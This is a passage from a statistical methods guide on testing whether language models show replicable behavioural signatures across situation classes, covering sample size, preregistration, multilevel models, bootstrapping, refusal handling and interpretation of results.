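A design with a high coefficient can still miss a change in a single cell. To detect a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 in one model's rate for one class with 80% probability, a researcher would need nearly 400 independent replies before the change and nearly 400 after. If one cell matters most, such as the main model under distress, the researcher should calculate its sample size separately.

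### What to fix before the main study

The researcher registers the index and the threshold before collecting the main data. A complete statement might read: "The pooled correlation between the models' distinctive profiles in set 1 and set 2, computed from rates, will be at least 0.60, with the lower end of its 95% interval above 0.40." She also records how she will treat refusals, which models form the panel, and what result would count against a signature.

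A dated public record of the study's rules is better than a private one. Hung committed his rules to the study's repository before collecting data, and states that this isn't the same as registering them with a third party. The researcher should use the pilot only for planning, since she may have dropped or rewritten scenarios after seeing its results. Gringras discarded his pilot data, about 130 cases per configuration, before the analysis.

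Researchers can still reasonably disagree about some choices. Gringras listed 29 of them and repeated his main analysis under 18 combinations of three: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and whether to count an unreadable answer as unsafe or as missing. A signature is weak evidence if it appears with rates but not with logits, or if it depends on one panel model. Readers can see this only if the researcher reports every version of the analysis.

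### Fitting the model and finding its uncertainty

The observed rates and the formula for G are enough for planning. For the main analysis, a multilevel logistic model makes better use of yes-or-no data. Let p be the probability that model m corrects the claim in wording j of scenario i, which belongs to class k. Then

ln[p/(1 − p)] = μ + a_m + b_k + c_mk + s_i + d_mi + t_j + w_mj.

As before, a_m is the model's level, b_k is the class effect and c_mk is the signature. s_i and t_j describe how hard a scenario and a wording are for all models, while d_mi and w_mj describe one model's particular responses to them. There is no term for runs because the logistic model already treats each reply as a weighted coin toss.

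In a multilevel analysis, the researcher assumes that the effects of each kind come from a normal distribution and estimates its variance, rather than estimating every scenario effect freely. This pulls effects based on few replies towards zero, so a language model that corrected 20 claims out of 20 gets a high but finite logit. The method also accepts unequal numbers of replies per cell.

To test replication within this model, a researcher can split c_mk into a part common to both scenario sets and a part specific to each. The common part's share of their total variance estimates how strongly the signatures would correlate between sets without noise. Estimating a single c_mk from both sets together can't show replication, because it assumes that c_mk is the same in both.

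The variances are in logits, so they can't go into the formula with a run variance of 0.150. She can instead simulate replies from the fitted model and calculate the correlation in rates. The choice of scale may also change the estimated shares of variance. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, the share due to wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1% on the logit scale, though the questions remained by far the largest source.

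Large models of this kind are sometimes replaced by simpler ones before publication. Gringras had registered a logistic model with a random effect for each case, but reported a simpler regression that only corrects the standard errors for similarity among replies to the same case. That regression is adequate for average effects, but it doesn't estimate how much the models' responses to scenarios vary, which a study of signatures needs. Hardy and Kim used Bayesian estimation, which gives an interval for every variance, and a conventional fit ranked the sources of variance consistently with it. Variance estimates are imprecise when a factor has few levels. With only three prompting strategies in their study, the strategy's share of the variance had a median of 0.02 but an interval from 0 to 0.58.

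For the distinctive values, a bootstrap over scenarios gives intervals that rely less on the normal distribution. The researcher draws scenarios at random with replacement within each class, keeping all the wordings, runs and models for each scenario drawn, and recomputes the distinctive profiles. She repeats both steps several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of results as the interval. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes the same procedure for questions with three attempts each, and *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) resamples complete questions from a study in which agents searched several times and repeatedly read the same evidence.

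Resampling single replies would treat 50 runs of one scenario as 50 independent pieces of evidence about the class, making the intervals for the class too narrow. For comparisons on identical prompts, the intervals can instead be too wide. Gringras found that ignoring the shared cases gave wider intervals than the bootstrap did, because a case that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the other too. A bootstrap needs a reasonable number of scenarios per class and is almost useless with only two.

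### Refusals and missing answers

Failures to answer vary systematically with the model and the question format. In Hung's study, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer every time, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so 63.3% of the time and refused 18.4% of the time. Asking models how much of one outcome they would trade for another produced usable answers 71.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for a format that described intensities in words.

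Hung's method required a score in every cell, so he dropped three of the eight language models, including Claude, and his coefficient applies only to the other five. A multilevel model would have let him keep all eight, but it can't make up for missing scores when a language model declines the questions on which it is unusual.

The way a researcher counts refusals can determine whether a model appears to have a signature. Suppose a model gets 100 false claims from distressed users. It corrects 50, lets 20 stand and declines to discuss the other 30. Its correction rate is 0.71 if she leaves out the refusals and 0.50 if she counts them as failures to correct. If its rate in casual chat is 0.70 with no refusals, distress appears to have almost no effect when she leaves refusals out, but appears to lower the rate by 0.20 when she counts them as failures.

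For most situation profiles, the second method should be the main one, because a user whose mistake the model doesn't discuss hasn't been corrected. The refusal rate should then be reported as a separate profile. For answers lost to technical faults, she can calculate the rate twice, first counting them all as corrections and then counting none. If the conclusion is the same both times, it doesn't depend on the missing answers. In Żatuchin's data, counting 136 empty answers as zero instead of missing changed the coefficient only from 0.96 to 0.95.

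When faults cluster in one model, the set-up needs to change. Hermes 3, one of the models Hung dropped, hit the length limit in 32.4% of its replies, a problem that a pilot could have revealed. The method for detecting refusals also needs checking. Gringras reports that using a keyword search instead of his judge model would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

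### Small panels and the search for a cut-off

Even with unlimited replies, a small panel gives an uncertain coefficient, because the signal variance depends on which models are in the panel. With five models and five classes, only 16 distinctive values are free to vary. If these values are roughly normal, a measured coefficient of 0.83 from the 50-scenario design has a 95% interval of about 0.69 to 0.93, and a measured 0.38 from the two-scenario design has an interval of 0 to 0.73. Using six models and four benchmarks, Gringras found a coefficient of 0.251 for overall safety, with an interval of 0.000 to 0.879. He concludes that a single composite score shouldn't decide whether to release a model.

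If the researcher can't enlarge the panel, she can limit her claims to the models she tested and report each distinctive value with its interval.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives 0.80 as a common cut-off for the coefficient in decisions about individuals and 0.70 in decisions about groups. Hardy and Kim cite a target of 0.65 for ratings of teaching. These values are rules of thumb. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, one quality had a coefficient of only 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, not because the raters disagreed more.

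A better threshold is based on which mistakes the researcher can tolerate. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, a measured distinctive value has the right sign about 75% of the time at a coefficient of 0.50, 85% at 0.80 and 90% at 0.90. So at the conventional 0.80, about one in seven statements such as "this model is unusually soft with distressed users" would be wrong about the direction, though mostly when the true difference is small. That may be acceptable for choosing which situations to examine next, but it's a poor basis for telling users that a model is safe for people in distress.

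### From results to conclusions

The researcher should report elevation and distinctive shape separately, each with an interval, because an average can hide large changes in opposite directions. Gringras tested six models inside several scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. One scaffold, which splits a task into parts and combines the results, changed the share of non-sycophantic answers by only 0.2 percentage points on average. But the share fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

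The descriptions in the table apply only if the intervals are narrow enough to support them. If the intervals are too wide, we can conclude only that the study needs more scenarios, runs or models.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Elevation recurs, but distinctive shape doesn't recur even on the same prompts | The models differ in level. There is no evidence of signatures |
| Raw profiles recur, but distinctive profiles don't | The models share a response to the situations |
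| Distinctive shape recurs on the same prompts but not after rewording | The models respond differently to particular wordings |
| It survives rewording but not a new scenario set | The models respond differently to particular scenarios, or the classes rest on the wrong feature |
| It recurs in a separately written scenario set | The models have signatures for these classes, relative to this panel and with these weights |
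| It recurs, but its scatter is only one or two percentage points | The signatures are real but may be too small to matter |
| Distinctive shape recurs while elevation changes | The pattern is stable and the overall rate isn't |
| Old and new checkpoints agree as well as repeat measurements of each | The update left the signature intact, as far as this test can detect |
| The result changes with the treatment of refusals | The models may differ mainly in when they decline to answer |
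| The coefficient is low and the error variances are small | The models in the panel respond almost alike |
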